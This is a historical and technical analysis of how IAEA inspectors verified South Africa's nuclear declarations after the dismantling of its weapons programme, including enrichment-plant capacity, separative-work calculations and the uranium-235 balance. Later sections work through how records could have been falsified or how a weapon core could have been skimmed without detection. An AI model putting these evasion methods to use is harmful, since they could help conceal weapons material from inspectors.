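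The IAEA's 1992 list of places visited does not include Building 5200 or Building 5100, which had been the base for the crew of the aborted test at Vastrap. The samples from Building 5000 were unlikely to reveal much, since traces of enriched uranium are expected in a critical facility. The IAEA published no results from them in 1992.

### The shed at Vastrap

The other sensitive visit was to Vastrap in the Kalahari, which had been in the newspapers since August 1977. That month, an American official told the *Washington Post* that the United States was "99 percent certain" South Africa was preparing for a nuclear test there. By 1992 the air force was using the site as a target range.

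The inspectors found a corrugated-metal building about twenty metres square. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. A large concrete ramp, apparently cast in place, lay along one side of the floor. The team took environmental samples and found no sign of past or current nuclear explosive testing there.

The building stood over a test shaft nearly 400 metres deep. Armscor had built it in the 1980s, when the government wanted to know how quickly it could carry out an underground test and needed to check that the shaft was still usable. ISIS reports that technicians pumped water out of the shaft under cover of the building and carried it away in containers, because dumping it on the desert floor might have alerted an intelligence agency. It also reports that the military held target practice at the same time to explain the activity.

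Kelley writes that the South Africans told the inspectors the building was a garage and hid the top of the shaft with a stand for draining engine oil. He dates this to the inspectors' first visit, in 1993. The date is probably wrong, because the workshop story and the concrete ramp are both in the IAEA report of September 1992. He adds that the inspectors found the shaft anyway. If they found it in 1992, they left it out of their report. South Africa admitted to both shafts only after de Klerk's speech.

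The inspectors' finding on Vastrap was correct, because nobody had ever tested a nuclear explosive there, but it revealed little about the site's purpose. They had walked around a building that Armscor had put up to hide a test shaft.

The inspectors did not visit a third site, near Mossel Bay on the Cape coast. The AEC had mentioned that it once chose the site for a research reactor but dropped the project before any construction, and the team saw no reason to go. In 1993 the IAEA reported that this site, Gouriqua, had belonged to the weapons programme. The planned reactor could have produced plutonium and tritium, and some rudimentary civil engineering had in fact taken place.

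### How honest the answers were

South Africa acted lawfully when it kept silent about the weapons and left the disused Building 5000 off its list. Its refusal to produce the shipping documents was not deceptive either, because the inspectors knew exactly what it was withholding.

The AEC's answers about Building 5000 and Mossel Bay were partly true. The building had been a critical facility run by the Reactor Development Group, and nobody had used it for years. But by calling it "general purpose", the AEC implied that it had an ordinary scientific function, when its main or only use had been to prepare a bomb. "Research reactor" was a fair name for the planned plant, but the AEC left out why the weapons programme wanted one.

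The explanation given at Vastrap was worse, though even it may not have been entirely false, since the air force may have kept some tools in the shed. But if Kelley is right about the oil-draining stand, somebody set up a prop to deceive the inspectors, and it seems fair to call that a lie. The AEC was not necessarily responsible for it, because the site belonged to the Defence Force and the IAEA did not record who gave the explanation.

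The deception worked because South Africa also had a large, legitimate nuclear industry. A country with two power reactors and an enrichment business might own a disused critical facility and have plans for a research reactor. Each answer sounded reasonable, and an inspector with no other information could not tell it from the truth. The IAEA noted in its report that South Africa was professing a policy of transparency at the time.

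None of the misleading answers concerned an amount of uranium, but the whole uranium account depended on plant records that the AEC had also supplied. When the inspectors learned in 1993 how selectively the AEC had described its buildings, they had more reason to test its figures independently.

### What "found no evidence" meant

The IAEA published its conclusions on 4 September 1992. The team had found "no evidence" that the list of facilities or the inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. The amounts in the initial report were consistent with the historical records, allowing for the difficulty of evaluating fifteen years of data. The IAEA had no other information suggesting that South Africa was hiding facilities or material.

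The same report described apparent discrepancies between the recorded amounts of U-235 entering and leaving each of the two enrichment plants. The AEC had considered its tails almost worthless and had measured them poorly, which the team thought might explain the discrepancies.

These two findings are slightly in tension. A discrepancy in the balance is some evidence that material is missing, even if bad measurement is the likelier cause. The team seems to have meant that it had found nothing that bad measurement could not explain. That was a reasonable judgement, because the operating records were consistent with one another and with the declared production. It was also provisional, and the team went back four times over the following year, partly to investigate the discrepancies.

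The inspectors could be broadly right about the uranium while the weapons programme stayed hidden because the HEU in each core had come from the AEC and returned there after some years in a bomb. Armscor had sent back the scrap as well. In 1992 the inspectors compared the HEU in the initial report with the amount that the AEC said it had sent to its conversion and fuel plants over the Y plant's lifetime. The HEU's time at Circle did not affect that comparison, as long as all of it came back. The IAEA's diagram of South Africa's uranium flows therefore showed fuel for Safari-1 and Koeberg, but no weapons.

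The weak point was the condition that all the uranium had come back. The inspectors could not check this in 1992 because they did not officially know that the uranium had left. A loss at Circle would have shown up only as a shortfall in the overall account, and a small shortfall would have been indistinguishable from measurement error.

South Africa declared the HEU from its weapons in its initial report, but concealed what it had been used for. In 1993 the IAEA compared the plant's possible output with the amounts in that report and found them consistent. It also concluded that all the HEU supplied to Armscor had been back with the AEC and under safeguards from the day the agreement took effect. The Belfer Center's later *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Olli Heinonen, correctly notes that neither the initial report nor the IAEA's 1992 report mentioned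 a weapons programme. But Heinonen appears to be mistaken in attributing the more confident findings of 1993 to the inclusion of HEU from the weapons that South Africa had not previously reported.

As for the phrase "found no evidence", how much it tells us depends on how likely the search was to find anything. Suppose that an inspector begins by thinking there is a probability h that a state is hiding material, and that the search would uncover it with probability d. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the state is hiding something falls to

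h × (1 − d) / (1 − h × d)

If there is a 20% probability that something is hidden, a search that had a 90% chance of detecting it but finds nothing lowers that probability to about 2%. A search that had a 10% chance lowers it only to about 18%, although inspectors could truthfully report after either search that they had found no evidence.

For the visits to buildings, d was plainly low. South Africa had kept a shaft nearly 400 metres deep out of the report of people who visited the site. For the uranium account, d was potentially much higher, because a hidden core would leave a gap between what the plant could have made and what the country declared. How high depended on whether the inspectors could reduce the uncertainty in that account to less than the amount of uranium in a bomb.

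### Suspicions before the announcement

In private, the inspectors were less reassured than their report implied. The weapon-grade metal at Pelindaba had understandably made them suspicious. ISIS estimates that the Y plant made about 400 kg of uranium enriched above 80%, far more than South Africa had any obvious civilian need for. The plant's fuel for Safari-1 was enriched to only 45%. The United States had earlier supplied the reactor with about 100 kg of weapon-grade fuel over ten years, and at that rate 400 kg would have lasted forty years. The AEC was also about to start diluting some of its HEU to below 5%, with IAEA inspectors watching.

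The IAEA could not share its suspicions because its rules forbid it to publish confidential safeguards information and the South African government insisted on strict secrecy. Reporters nevertheless learned that the stock of weapon-grade uranium existed, and later stories estimated its size and described the old weapons buildings at Pelindaba.

These leaks mostly confirmed what foreign governments already believed. Pabian writes that the discovery of the Kalahari site in 1977 had removed most doubts about South Africa's intentions. He says the question for American officials was less "would they, or could they, than to what extent did they".

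The ANC had raised the same question in late 1992, when it complained that the government might have concealed weapon-grade uranium from the inspectors. This was exactly what the inspectors had been sent to verify, and de Klerk's confession did not settle it. *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* (Dixon, 1993), an article for the left-wing Australian paper *Green Left*, quotes the statement the ANC issued on the day of the speech. The ANC welcomed the government's compliance with the NPT but was concerned that the treaty did not require South Africa to reveal its earlier activities. It demanded the official report on the dismantling and an account of "what has happened to every gram of the stockpile of weapons-grade uranium".

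Dixon also reports a calculation by Gary Milhollin, a nuclear weapons expert in Washington, that seemed to justify the ANC's fears. Milhollin estimated that six bombs would have required 150 kg of enriched uranium. South Africa was thought to have another 250 kg, so well over half of its stock appeared to be unaccounted for.

Milhollin's total of 400 kg agrees with the later ISIS estimate, but he mistakenly assumed that each bomb used only 25 kg, less than half the amount in South Africa's design. The seven cores contained roughly 385 kg in total, so nearly all of the apparently missing uranium had been in the weapons. It was still unclear whether the Y plant had made more than 400 kg.

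## What the enrichment plant could have produced

*Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright 2015) estimates that the Y plant produced about 990 kg of highly enriched uranium over its lifetime, with an average enrichment of 68%. It estimates that the weapons programme received about 478 kg, enriched to 87% on average, and that another 92 kg, enriched to 90%, went into reactor fuel. The earlier ISIS figure of 400 kg covered only uranium enriched above 80%, and now looks low even for that material.

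The inspectors needed to know whether the plant could have made more than South Africa declared. One of the investigators, quoted by PNNL, an American government laboratory, recalls that comparing the U-235 that went in with the U-235 that came out was hopeless at first, because almost all the material was in the neglected tails. So the investigators used the plant's logs to reconstruct fifteen years of operation, estimated the losses, and worked out how much HEU the plant could reasonably have made. VERTIC (2021), a London group that studies treaty verification, describes South Africa as the only practical attempt to verify the output of an enrichment programme that had run outside safeguards.

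### Tubes, stages and the cascade

The Y plant processed uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that turns to gas when gently heated. Operators mixed a little of it into a large volume of hydrogen, which allowed the heavy gas to move much faster, and forced the mixture through holes in the side of a small fixed tube. Stumpf calls this device a stationary-wall vortex tube. It worked like a centrifuge, except that the gas spun while the tube stayed still. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the gas spiralled towards the ends of the tube, where the spiral tightened several-fold. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier, so they drifted outwards and left at the side, while a stream slightly richer in uranium-235 went straight out of the end.

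One pass through a tube enriches uranium only slightly. In *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994), Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, gives a separation of at least 2.7% per stage, meaning that the ratio of U-235 to U-238 changes by about that much. Natural uranium has one part of U-235 to about 140 of U-238, and 90% HEU has nine parts to one, so the ratio has to rise about 1,250-fold. At 2.7% per stage, that takes about 270 stages even in a perfect arrangement.

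Engineers join the stages into a cascade. Each stage sends its richer stream up to the next stage and its poorer stream back to the one before. Natural uranium enters near the bottom, and the product comes out at the top and the tails at the bottom.

When operators first fill a cascade, it contains natural uranium throughout, and the enrichment builds up gradually towards the top. The Y plant took ten months to deliver its first HEU after the full cascade started. This complicated the audit, because the plant could run for months, drawing electricity and discharging tails, without producing any HEU.

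Sources disagree on whether the Y plant used a technique called Helikon. Kelley applies the name to the plant's whole process and seems to mean the separation process itself. Cochran uses it for a way of packing several separation stages into one module, and writes that only the later Z plant used Helikon and that reports of its use at the Y plant are wrong. Cochran's usage is more exact and he is probably right, but the disagreement does not affect the calculation of output.

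### Separative work

Kilograms are a poor measure of what an enrichment plant can do, because the same machinery can make a lot of LEU or a little HEU. Engineers instead use separative work, which they count in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F, P and T are again the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, f, p and t are their assays, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. To calculate separative work, multiply each mass by its V, add the results for product and tails, and subtract the result for feed.

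Take 1 kg of 90% HEU made from natural uranium, with tails of 0.456%, the average that the AEC published for the Y plant. The mass formula gives the feed:

F = (0.9 − 0.00456) / (0.00711 − 0.00456) = about 351 kg

About 350 kg of the feed becomes tails. The value function V is 1.758 for the product, 5.337 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by the corresponding mass gives separative work of 1.8 + 1,868.7 − 1,709.7, or roughly 160 SWU.

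A 55 kg core on these terms needs about 19 tonnes of natural uranium and 8,800 SWU. With tails of 0.3%, it would need 12 tonnes of uranium but about 10,600 SWU. Leaving more U-235 in the tails uses more feed but less separative work per kilogram of HEU, so an inspector who knows a plant's capacity in SWU also needs the tails assay to calculate how much HEU it could have produced.

According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the Y plant had a design capacity of 10,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, and later improvements raised its potential to 20,000, but its actual output was probably closer to 10,000. At that rate, with 0.456% tails, it could make about 62 kg of 90% HEU a year, slightly more than one core.

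### Fifteen years of stops and starts

The plant spent more than a third of its life not producing HEU.

| Period | What the plant was doing | HEU withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1974 to March 1977 | Engineers commissioned it in sections, from the lower end | No |
| March 1977 to January 1978 | The full cascade ran and built up its enrichment | No |
| January 1978 to August 1979 | Producing HEU of up to about 80% | Yes |
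| August 1979 to April 1980 | Shut down after a chemical accident | No |
| April 1980 to July 1981 | Running again and rebuilding its enrichment | No |
| July 1981 to June 1986 | Producing HEU | Yes |
| June to December 1986 | Producing 3.25% LEU for test fuel for Koeberg | No |
| December 1986 to November 1989 | Producing HEU | Yes |
| 1 February 1990 | Closed | No |

Cochran counts 115.5 months of HEU production because he assumes production continued until the plant closed. The AEC told the IAEA that production ended in November 1989, the month de Klerk approved the plan to give up the weapons. That end date would reduce Cochran's figure by two or three months.

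Accounts of the 1979 accident agree on the chemistry but differ on the cause. Stumpf describes a "massive catalytic in-process gas reaction" between the uranium hexafluoride and the hydrogen. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, which draws on a 1997 book by Albright and colleagues, the reaction turned the hexafluoride into solid uranium tetrafluoride. The solid collected on filters meant to catch dust from the pumps, and it formed faster as it built up. Nobody fully understood why, because the engineers could not reproduce the effect in a laboratory.

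Kelley blames contaminated feed. He writes that the plant worked well on pure uranium hexafluoride from France, but that it switched to South African material in 1979 and contaminants quickly blocked the tiny holes in the tubes. The IAEA's account gives his explanation some support, since the AEC said it had imported natural uranium to feed the plant only until 1979. Contaminated feed could also have set off the reaction that Stumpf describes, so both explanations may be right.

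The operators never solved the problem, but they learned to manage it. After the restart they kept careful logs and used them to decide when to replace the filters. Stumpf's claim that the plant otherwise ran "very smoothly" is therefore rather generous. Output also varied for more ordinary reasons. The AEC told the inspectors that it had installed improved separating elements, withdrawn LEU for Koeberg fuel, and briefly fed the plant with depleted uranium.

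### Lowering the ceiling

The interruptions greatly reduce the maximum amount the plant could have produced. The following figures assume natural uranium feed, tails of 0.456%, and that all the separative work went into making 90% HEU.

| Assumption | Separative work | 90% HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen full years at 20,000 SWU a year | 300,000 SWU | about 1,870 kg |
| Only the 115.5 months of HEU production, at 20,000 | 192,500 SWU | about 1,200 kg |
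| The same months at 15,000 | 144,000 SWU | about 900 kg |
| The same months at 10,000 | 96,000 SWU | about 600 kg |

Albright's 990 kg cannot be compared directly with the last column, because much of it was enriched to well below 90%. Making that mixture would have taken about 120,000 SWU, or some 12,400 a year over the months of HEU production, which is plausible for a plant designed for 10,000 to 15,000 a year. But the last two rows differ by 300 kg, enough for more than five cores, and nobody could choose between them without knowing how well the plant had worked from month to month.

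Cochran started instead from the quantity of tails. If the plant had produced all of them while making 90% HEU, it would have made about 1,060 kg. But it also discharged tails during its two start-ups, when it made no product. Cochran did not know how long it took to rebuild the enrichment or how much of each start-up was spent on repairs and adjustments, so he assumed seven months for each start-up, give or take three. That removes about 106 kg of HEU (nearly two cores) from the total, with an uncertainty of about 46 kg (nearly one core). His ceiling is then about 950 kg, or about 840 kg after allowing for the fuel the plant made for Safari-1 and Koeberg.

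Chemical losses lower the ceiling further. Albright lists 144 kg of HEU that left the Y plant in used filters and 93 kg that left as powder, both at an average enrichment of 42%. The separative work in that material could have produced about 105 kg of 90% HEU. The plant also lost separative work when streams of different enrichment accidentally mixed inside the cascade. The filters and powder still existed and could be measured, but this mixing left no material to weigh.

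All these ceilings assume natural uranium as feed. The Z plant next door was in full operation from August 1988, producing LEU. If the Y plant had used 3.25% LEU as feed and discharged tails at the natural level, it would have needed only about 57 SWU for each kilogram of 90% HEU, so it could have made almost three times as much. Over the last fifteen months of HEU production, at 10,000 SWU a year, that would have added more than 140 kg of HEU.

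The inspectors had some protection against this. The AEC gave them the registers of what had gone into the Y plant, and tails as rich as natural uranium would have looked odd. But the sample analysis that the IAEA reported in 1992 ruled out only imported LEU as feed. When the IAEA published its finding on the Y plant's capacity in 1993, it was just starting to examine an unexplained discrepancy in the Z plant's account, which it had given lower priority. The Z plant could not make HEU, so that order made sense, but the discrepancy had some bearing on how much HEU the Y plant could have made.

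### The audit of the logs

In the year after its 1992 spot checks, the IAEA team reviewed the plant's operating periods and the shutdowns between them. By September 1993 it had examined many thousands of records. The AEC gave it copies of several thousand of them, samples of the originals, and technical reports written while the plant was running. Stumpf says that matching the records to the declared output took 21 months in all.

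The records were useful because they described the same events in different ways. The IAEA lists data on electricity use, logs of when the plant, the cascade and individual stages were available, operating settings, and registers of feed and product. Suppose a log shows a group of stages out of service for three weeks. Electricity use should fall over the same weeks, and if the stages were near the top of the cascade, the product register should show less HEU, or HEU of a lower assay, soon afterwards. When the stages return to service, electricity use should recover before the product does. An inspector can trace any such interruption through the other files. Steady months offer much less to check, which is presumably why the team concentrated on periods when production had fluctuated.

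The shutdowns and restarts deserved the most suspicion. According to the AEC, the plant ran from April 1980 to July 1981 without delivering any HEU, a period 50% longer than the first start-up. At 10,000 SWU a year, fifteen months of enrichment could produce about 78 kg of 90% HEU, though some of that work had to go into refilling the cascade. The operators were recovering from an accident they did not understand, which could innocently explain the delay, but the restart would also have been a good opportunity to secretly withdraw enough HEU for a weapon core.

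The plant's compressors drew power whether the operators were withdrawing HEU, making LEU or just building up the enrichment. Electricity data can therefore set an upper limit on how much separating the plant did, but on their own they cannot show what it produced or where the product went. The data also came from the AEC. Comparing them with the national utility's bills would have made them stronger evidence, but the IAEA does not mention such a comparison.

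### The years without electricity data

The electricity figures began in 1980, after the plant had already made the HEU for the first device.

At 10,000 SWU a year, the plant could have made about 110 kg of 80% HEU between January 1978 and August 1979, twice as much as the first core contained. It probably made less, because Cochran describes production as low for about the first ten months. Declared material may also account for part of the difference. Albright estimates that about 124 kg of the HEU assigned to weapons was around 80% enriched, more than two cores' worth, although some of it may have been made after the restart.

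Even so, for those nineteen months the inspectors had no measurement of the plant's activity that was independent of the people who recorded how much uranium went in and out. This left them with one fewer way to detect a false log. They still had the feed and product registers and the operating records, which they found consistent.

The argument that South Africa had no core to spare for the double flash of September 1979 rests on the plant's production records from that period. The date of the first core is disputed. Cochran writes that the plant had made enough HEU for it by the end of 1978, while the IAEA says the second half of 1979. If Cochran were right, South Africa could have had a fair part of a second core by the night of the flash. The IAEA's date is more reliable, since its inspectors had read the logs and Cochran was relying largely on public talks and papers by Stumpf, but it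 depends on the logs being genuine.

### The finding of 1993 and how to fake it

In September 1993 the IAEA judged it reasonable to conclude that the amounts of HEU the Y plant could have produced were "consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". It based this conclusion on the operating records and on technical data from the AEC.

The IAEA did not publish the plant's capacity, a margin of error or the declared total of HEU. South African officials objected to releasing the total because all the HEU was in one place. Cochran thought this made little sense because the world already knew that the store held enough for at least six bombs. The inspectors' lost working papers might have contained these figures. Kelley recounts that the IAEA did not share its detailed findings with any member state, so there was no second copy. He also says that a file clerk destroyed some of the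 last surviving papers in 2009.

An outsider therefore has to judge the finding by how hard the evidence would have been to fake. Suppose the AEC had made one extra 55 kg core of 90% HEU and wanted to hide it. At 10,000 SWU a year, the plant would have needed ten or eleven months to enrich the uranium, using 19 tonnes of feed and leaving nearly as much in tails.

The crudest way to hide production would have been to record the plant as idle while it was running. The forger would then have had to change the availability logs for the stages, the operating settings, the feed and product registers, the records of filter changes and, from 1980, the electricity figures, and keep them all consistent for each day. The plant employed 250 people in three shifts, so the false entries would have needed to look as if many people had written them. A forger who started only when the government decided to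 disarm would have had about two years before the inspectors arrived. The specimens of original records added to the risk, because a laboratory could examine their ink and paper. The IAEA did not say whether anyone had done so.

Falsifying the logs as the plant ran would have avoided the problem of old paper, but it would have required unusual foresight, even though the government held occasional talks about joining the NPT during the 1980s. The operators also needed accurate logs to know when to change the filters, so false entries could have led to another accident. They could have kept a second, true set for themselves, but then more people would have known about the fraud and there would have been more paper to destroy.

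A better way to hide HEU would have been to report the running hours truthfully and exaggerate the losses. The electricity data would then be genuine, and the missing HEU would appear to have stuck to the filters or mixed back into the cascade. The inspectors' case was weakest here because they learned about the losses from the AEC's own technical reports, which described effects that the IAEA called unique to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials. No other country had run such a plant, so the inspectors had no comparison, and even the AEC's engineers could not reproduce the main reaction. The best defence was that the reports dated from the plant's working life, and that uranium caught on the filters should still be there to measure.

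The August 1979 accident probably involved too little uranium to account for a whole missing core, although it would have been the most convenient excuse for missing uranium. After the plant closed, the operators drained about 77 kg of HEU from the cascade, containing 28 kg of U-235. If the cascade held a similar amount at the time of the accident, no more than about 28 kg of U-235 could have been destroyed. A 55 kg core of 80% HEU contains 44 kg of U-235.

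Skimming would have been much harder to detect. Spread over 115 months, 55 kg is less than half a kilogram a month, or about 7% of the plant's average output measured as 90% HEU equivalent. A forger would have needed to alter only the product records, making the plant look slightly less efficient than it was. The capacity finding makes a hidden stock of several hundred kilograms very unlikely, because producing it would have required years of undeclared work or a large supply of undeclared LEU. But the finding cannot rule out the skimming of a single core, because estimates of what the plant could have made differ by far more than 7%.

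## The uranium-235 balance and its uncertainty

Unlike estimates of the Y plant's capacity, the IAEA team's other large calculation, the U-235 balance, does not depend on how well the plant ran. The U-235 that entered the plant had to come out somewhere, whatever went wrong inside the cascade. By measuring the other streams and residues, the inspectors could calculate how much U-235 the HEU should contain and compare the result with South Africa's declaration.

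By the AEC's own published figures, the uranium-235 balance had a margin of error of about 526 kg, enough for ten of South Africa's bombs.

### The two balance equations

The IAEA never published its calculation, and the fullest public version is the one in Cochran's 1994 paper. It uses the usual balances for total uranium and for U-235, with HEU and LEU as separate products:

F = H + L + T

xF × F = xH × H + xL × L + xT × T

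F is the mass of natural uranium fed into the plant over its lifetime. H, L and T are the masses of HEU, LEU and tails that came out. Each x is the assay, or fraction of U-235, of the stream whose letter follows it, so xT is the tails assay.

Cochran had no figure for the feed. He therefore substituted the first equation into the second, which removes F, and solved for xH × H, the mass of U-235 in the HEU:

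xH × H = xH / (xH − xF) × [(xF − xT) × T − (xL − xF) × L]

The term (xF − xT) × T is the U-235 that the plant removed from the tails, relative to the same mass of natural uranium. The term (xL − xF) × L is the part of this U-235 that went into the LEU, and the rest must be in the HEU. The fraction in front is a small correction, about 1.008 for 90% enriched HEU.

The AEC had published two of the inputs to this formula, 0.00711 for xF and an average of 0.00456 for xT, but not the mass of the tails. Cochran gives that mass as 370,643 kg, a South African estimate he obtained from unnamed sources.

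### Why the tails dominated the error

At an assay of 0.456%, the 370,643 kg of tails contain about 1,690 kg of U-235, nearly two thirds of all the U-235 fed into the plant and more than twice the amount in the HEU. A modest percentage error in the tails figure therefore causes a large error in the HEU estimate.

The AEC accounted for its enriched uranium much more carefully than its depleted uranium. In 1992 the IAEA reported that the AEC's methods of accounting for enriched uranium were in line with safeguards practice at the time. For depleted uranium, the AEC had no formal measurement control programme, meaning regular checks of its instruments and procedures against known standards. According to Cochran, the AEC neither weighed nor assayed the depleted uranium, or tails, accurately. It stored the tails as uranium hexafluoride in some 600 cylinders, typically filled in five or six layers.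 Because the assay of the tails varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the plant's life, layers in the same cylinder could differ considerably, and a sample from one layer could be a poor guide to the others.

The AEC put the uncertainty in the average assay at 0.00071, or 0.071 percentage points. This is one standard deviation, usually written σ. In the formula, any error in xT is multiplied by the whole mass of tails, so the resulting uncertainty in the HEU is approximately

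σ(U-235 in HEU) = T × σ(xT) = 370,643 × 0.00071 = 263 kg

Two standard deviations are 526 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true figure lies within 526 kg of the calculated one about 95% of the time. The AEC published exactly the same figure, which suggests that it had allowed for no other source of error.

Leaving out the other sources of error was reasonable. A 1% error in measuring the U-235 in the HEU would shift the comparison by 6 or 7 kg. A 1% error in the weight of the tails would shift it by about 10 kg, so even a 5% weighing error would matter far less than the error in the assay. Some of the HEU was hard to measure, including about 99 kg of U-235 in used filters and powder, according to Albright's figures. But even if the AEC had been wrong about that material by a fifth, the error would have been only about 20 kg.

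The relative uncertainty also grows during the calculation. An uncertainty of 0.071 points is 15.6% of the tails assay, but 28% of the 0.255-point difference between feed and tails, which the calculation uses. Some of the tails came from start-ups and from making reactor fuel, but the weapons material is calculated as the remainder, so its uncertainty includes the errors in those tails too. This brings the uncertainty in the calculated weapons HEU to about 35% for one standard deviation and 70% for two.

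Cochran's paper gives a figure of 256 kg in its abstract and once in the text. This is almost certainly 526 with two digits transposed, since the AEC's statement and the paper's later discussion both give 526. The same error appears in a draft from the previous autumn, *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran 1993).

The AEC's uncertainty of 0.071 points is a little odd. If the AEC had measured each of the 600 cylinders separately, with an independent error of 0.071 points each time, most of the errors would have cancelled out, and the uncertainty in the average would have been only about 0.003 points, or 11 kg of U-235. An uncertainty of 0.071 points in the average implies that the AEC took very few samples, or that the same error affected all of them, as it would with a badly calibrated instrument. The AEC may also have quoted the spread between cylinders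 by mistake, which would overstate the uncertainty in the average. Cochran does not explain how the AEC arrived at the number.

### Cochran's missing hundred kilograms

Applying the formula to all 370,643 kg of tails, and allowing for about 2.5 tonnes of LEU for Koeberg, gives an estimate of about 889 kg of U-235 in the HEU. Cochran subtracted about 95 kg for the tails from the plant's two start-ups, which he put at 37,000 kg, and another 36 kg for the U-235 in 80 kg of 45% enriched uranium that he set aside for Safari-1. That left 758 kg, equivalent to 843 kg of 90% enriched HEU.

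In the 1993 draft, Cochran underestimated the start-up tails, at 15,000 kg, and thought the plant had spent about eleven months making LEU, when it had spent six. Correcting both mistakes changed his U-235 estimate by only 10 kg, partly by luck, because they had opposite effects.

The amount South Africa had declared was secret, so Cochran inferred it from Stumpf's reply to press reports about the discrepancy. In July 1993 Stumpf said that the uncertainty of 526 kg was over five times the "actual discrepancy", which meant the discrepancy was less than 105 kg. Cochran reasoned that Stumpf would have said "six times" if he could, so it was probably more than 88 kg, though he conceded in a note that it might be smaller. He also inferred that South Africa had declared less than the calculation predicted, because otherwise the matter would hardly have been an issue.

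| Quantity | U-235 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, two standard deviations | 526 kg | Published by the AEC |
| Calculated content of the HEU | 758 kg | Cochran's calculation, including his guesses about start-ups and fuel |
| Gap, upper limit | 105 kg | Follows from Stumpf's remark |
| Gap, lower limit | 88 kg | Cochran's inference from what Stumpf did not say |
| Declared as on hand | about 662 kg | Cochran's subtraction of the gap from 758 kg |

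Cochran gives the last figure a margin of only 49 kg, compared with an uncertainty of 526 kg. The smaller margin is defensible because he was trying to reconstruct a number that the AEC knew and he did not. If the AEC had used too low a tails assay, its calculated total and its gap would both be too high by the same amount, and the error would cancel out when he subtracted one from the other. The remaining 49 kg comes mostly from his guesses about the start-ups.

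### The gap in bombs

A gap of 88 to 105 kg of U-235 corresponds to 97 to 117 kg of HEU enriched to 90%. How alarming that is depends on the type of weapon. The IAEA's yardstick is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For HEU, this is 25 kg of U-235.

| Yardstick | U-235 in each | Gap of 88 to 105 kg | Uncertainty of 526 kg |
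|---|---|---|---|
| South African core, 55 kg at 90% | 49.5 kg | about 2 | more than 10 |
| IAEA significant quantity | 25 kg | 3.5 to 4 | 21 |
| Implosion weapon, on Cochran's assumptions | 12.5 kg | 7 to 8 | 42 |

Some critics consider the IAEA's significant quantity much too large. A study of IAEA safeguards from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center discusses a proposal to cut it by a factor of about eight. The gap in the uranium-235 balance would then be about thirty significant quantities.

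Stumpf's comparison shows that the gap was no evidence of cheating. The gap was between a third and two fifths of one standard deviation. With measurement errors that large, a plant where no one cheated would show a discrepancy of at least that size, in one direction or the other, about seven times in ten. Stumpf evidently meant the comparison to be reassuring, but if the AEC had measured its tails even more carelessly, the gap would have looked smaller still relative to the uncertainty.

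It was not evidence of honesty either. Suppose an inspector initially sees a 20% chance that South Africa has hidden two cores containing 99 kg of U-235 in total. A gap of about 96 kg is almost exactly what two hidden cores would produce, but it should raise the inspector's estimate only to 21%. A perfect balance should lower it to 19%. On these figures, the balance could have revealed the theft of half a tonne of U-235, but it provided almost no evidence about whether South Africa had hidden enough for a bomb or two.

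The formula also depends on the tails that the plant declares, a weakness that better measurements would not fix. Producing one 55 kg core leaves about 19 tonnes of tails, enough to fill about 31 of the 600 cylinders. If somebody had hidden both the core and those cylinders, the remaining tails and the remaining HEU would still have matched. The feed registers offered some protection, since anyone hiding them would also have had to remove 19 tonnes of natural uranium from the registers. Someone who hid the core but left its tails in the yard would have relied on the poor measurements to conceal the mismatch between the tails and the declared HEU.

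The plant also briefly used depleted uranium as feed. This does not affect the total if the plant was recycling its own tails. If the depleted uranium came from elsewhere and had the same assay as the average tails, the expected U-235 in the HEU would fall by about 10 kg for each 1% of the feed it replaced. The IAEA did not say how much was used.

### Material unaccounted for

The AEC had already been drawing up material balances of its own. Nuclear accountants call the difference in such a balance material unaccounted for, or MUF:

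MUF = B + R − S − E

B is the inventory at the start of the period, R the material received, S the material sent out and E the inventory at the end. MUF is rarely zero, even in a well-run plant, because every term contains measurement errors. A positive figure may result from theft, but it may equally result from uranium stuck in a pipe or a scale that reads slightly low.

The AEC reported the material unaccounted for (MUF) at both enrichment plants to its management board and focused mainly on the HEU, which was worth money. The IAEA team had the yearly figures but left them out of its evaluation because they were too uncertain. The plants lacked suitable instruments for measuring the uranium still inside the equipment, and managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to drain the condensers or move material somewhere it could be measured.

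A balance over the plant's whole life avoids most of this trouble. Suppose accountants underestimated the uranium inside the cascade by 20 kg one December. They would record a 20 kg loss that year and a 20 kg gain the next, because each year's closing inventory is the next year's opening inventory. Over fifteen years such errors cancel. The plant was empty when it started and the operators drained it after it closed, so only residues remain to be found. Errors in the tails assay do not cancel, because tails left the plant every year. If the AEC always read the assay too low, the shortfall kept growing.

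This helps explain why the inspectors calculated a balance for the plant's lifetime. It also explains why the tails then became their main problem.

### How the IAEA reduced the discrepancy

In September 1993 the IAEA announced a "substantial reduction" in the Y plant's discrepancy. The team's return visits and its review of the operating and shutdown records had produced "clarifications". The IAEA thought it reasonable to conclude, allowing for the uncertainties normal in such data, that the HEU, LEU and depleted uranium from the plant were consistent with the uranium fed into it.

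Kelley writes that about a dozen people studied the material records and measured uranium compounds. Much of the work was arithmetic. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with people who worked on these inspections, one inspector recalls reconstructing the plant's operation "with hand calculators". The inspectors also roughly measured the uranium in waste drums to close the balance.

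The IAEA did not publish the size of the discrepancy before or after the reduction. It also did not publish the mass of the feed or the tails, the assay it had used, the margin of error or the nature of the clarifications. Outsiders cannot be sure which discrepancy Cochran was estimating. Stumpf made his remark only seven weeks before the IAEA's report appeared, so his "actual discrepancy" may already have reflected some of the year's work.

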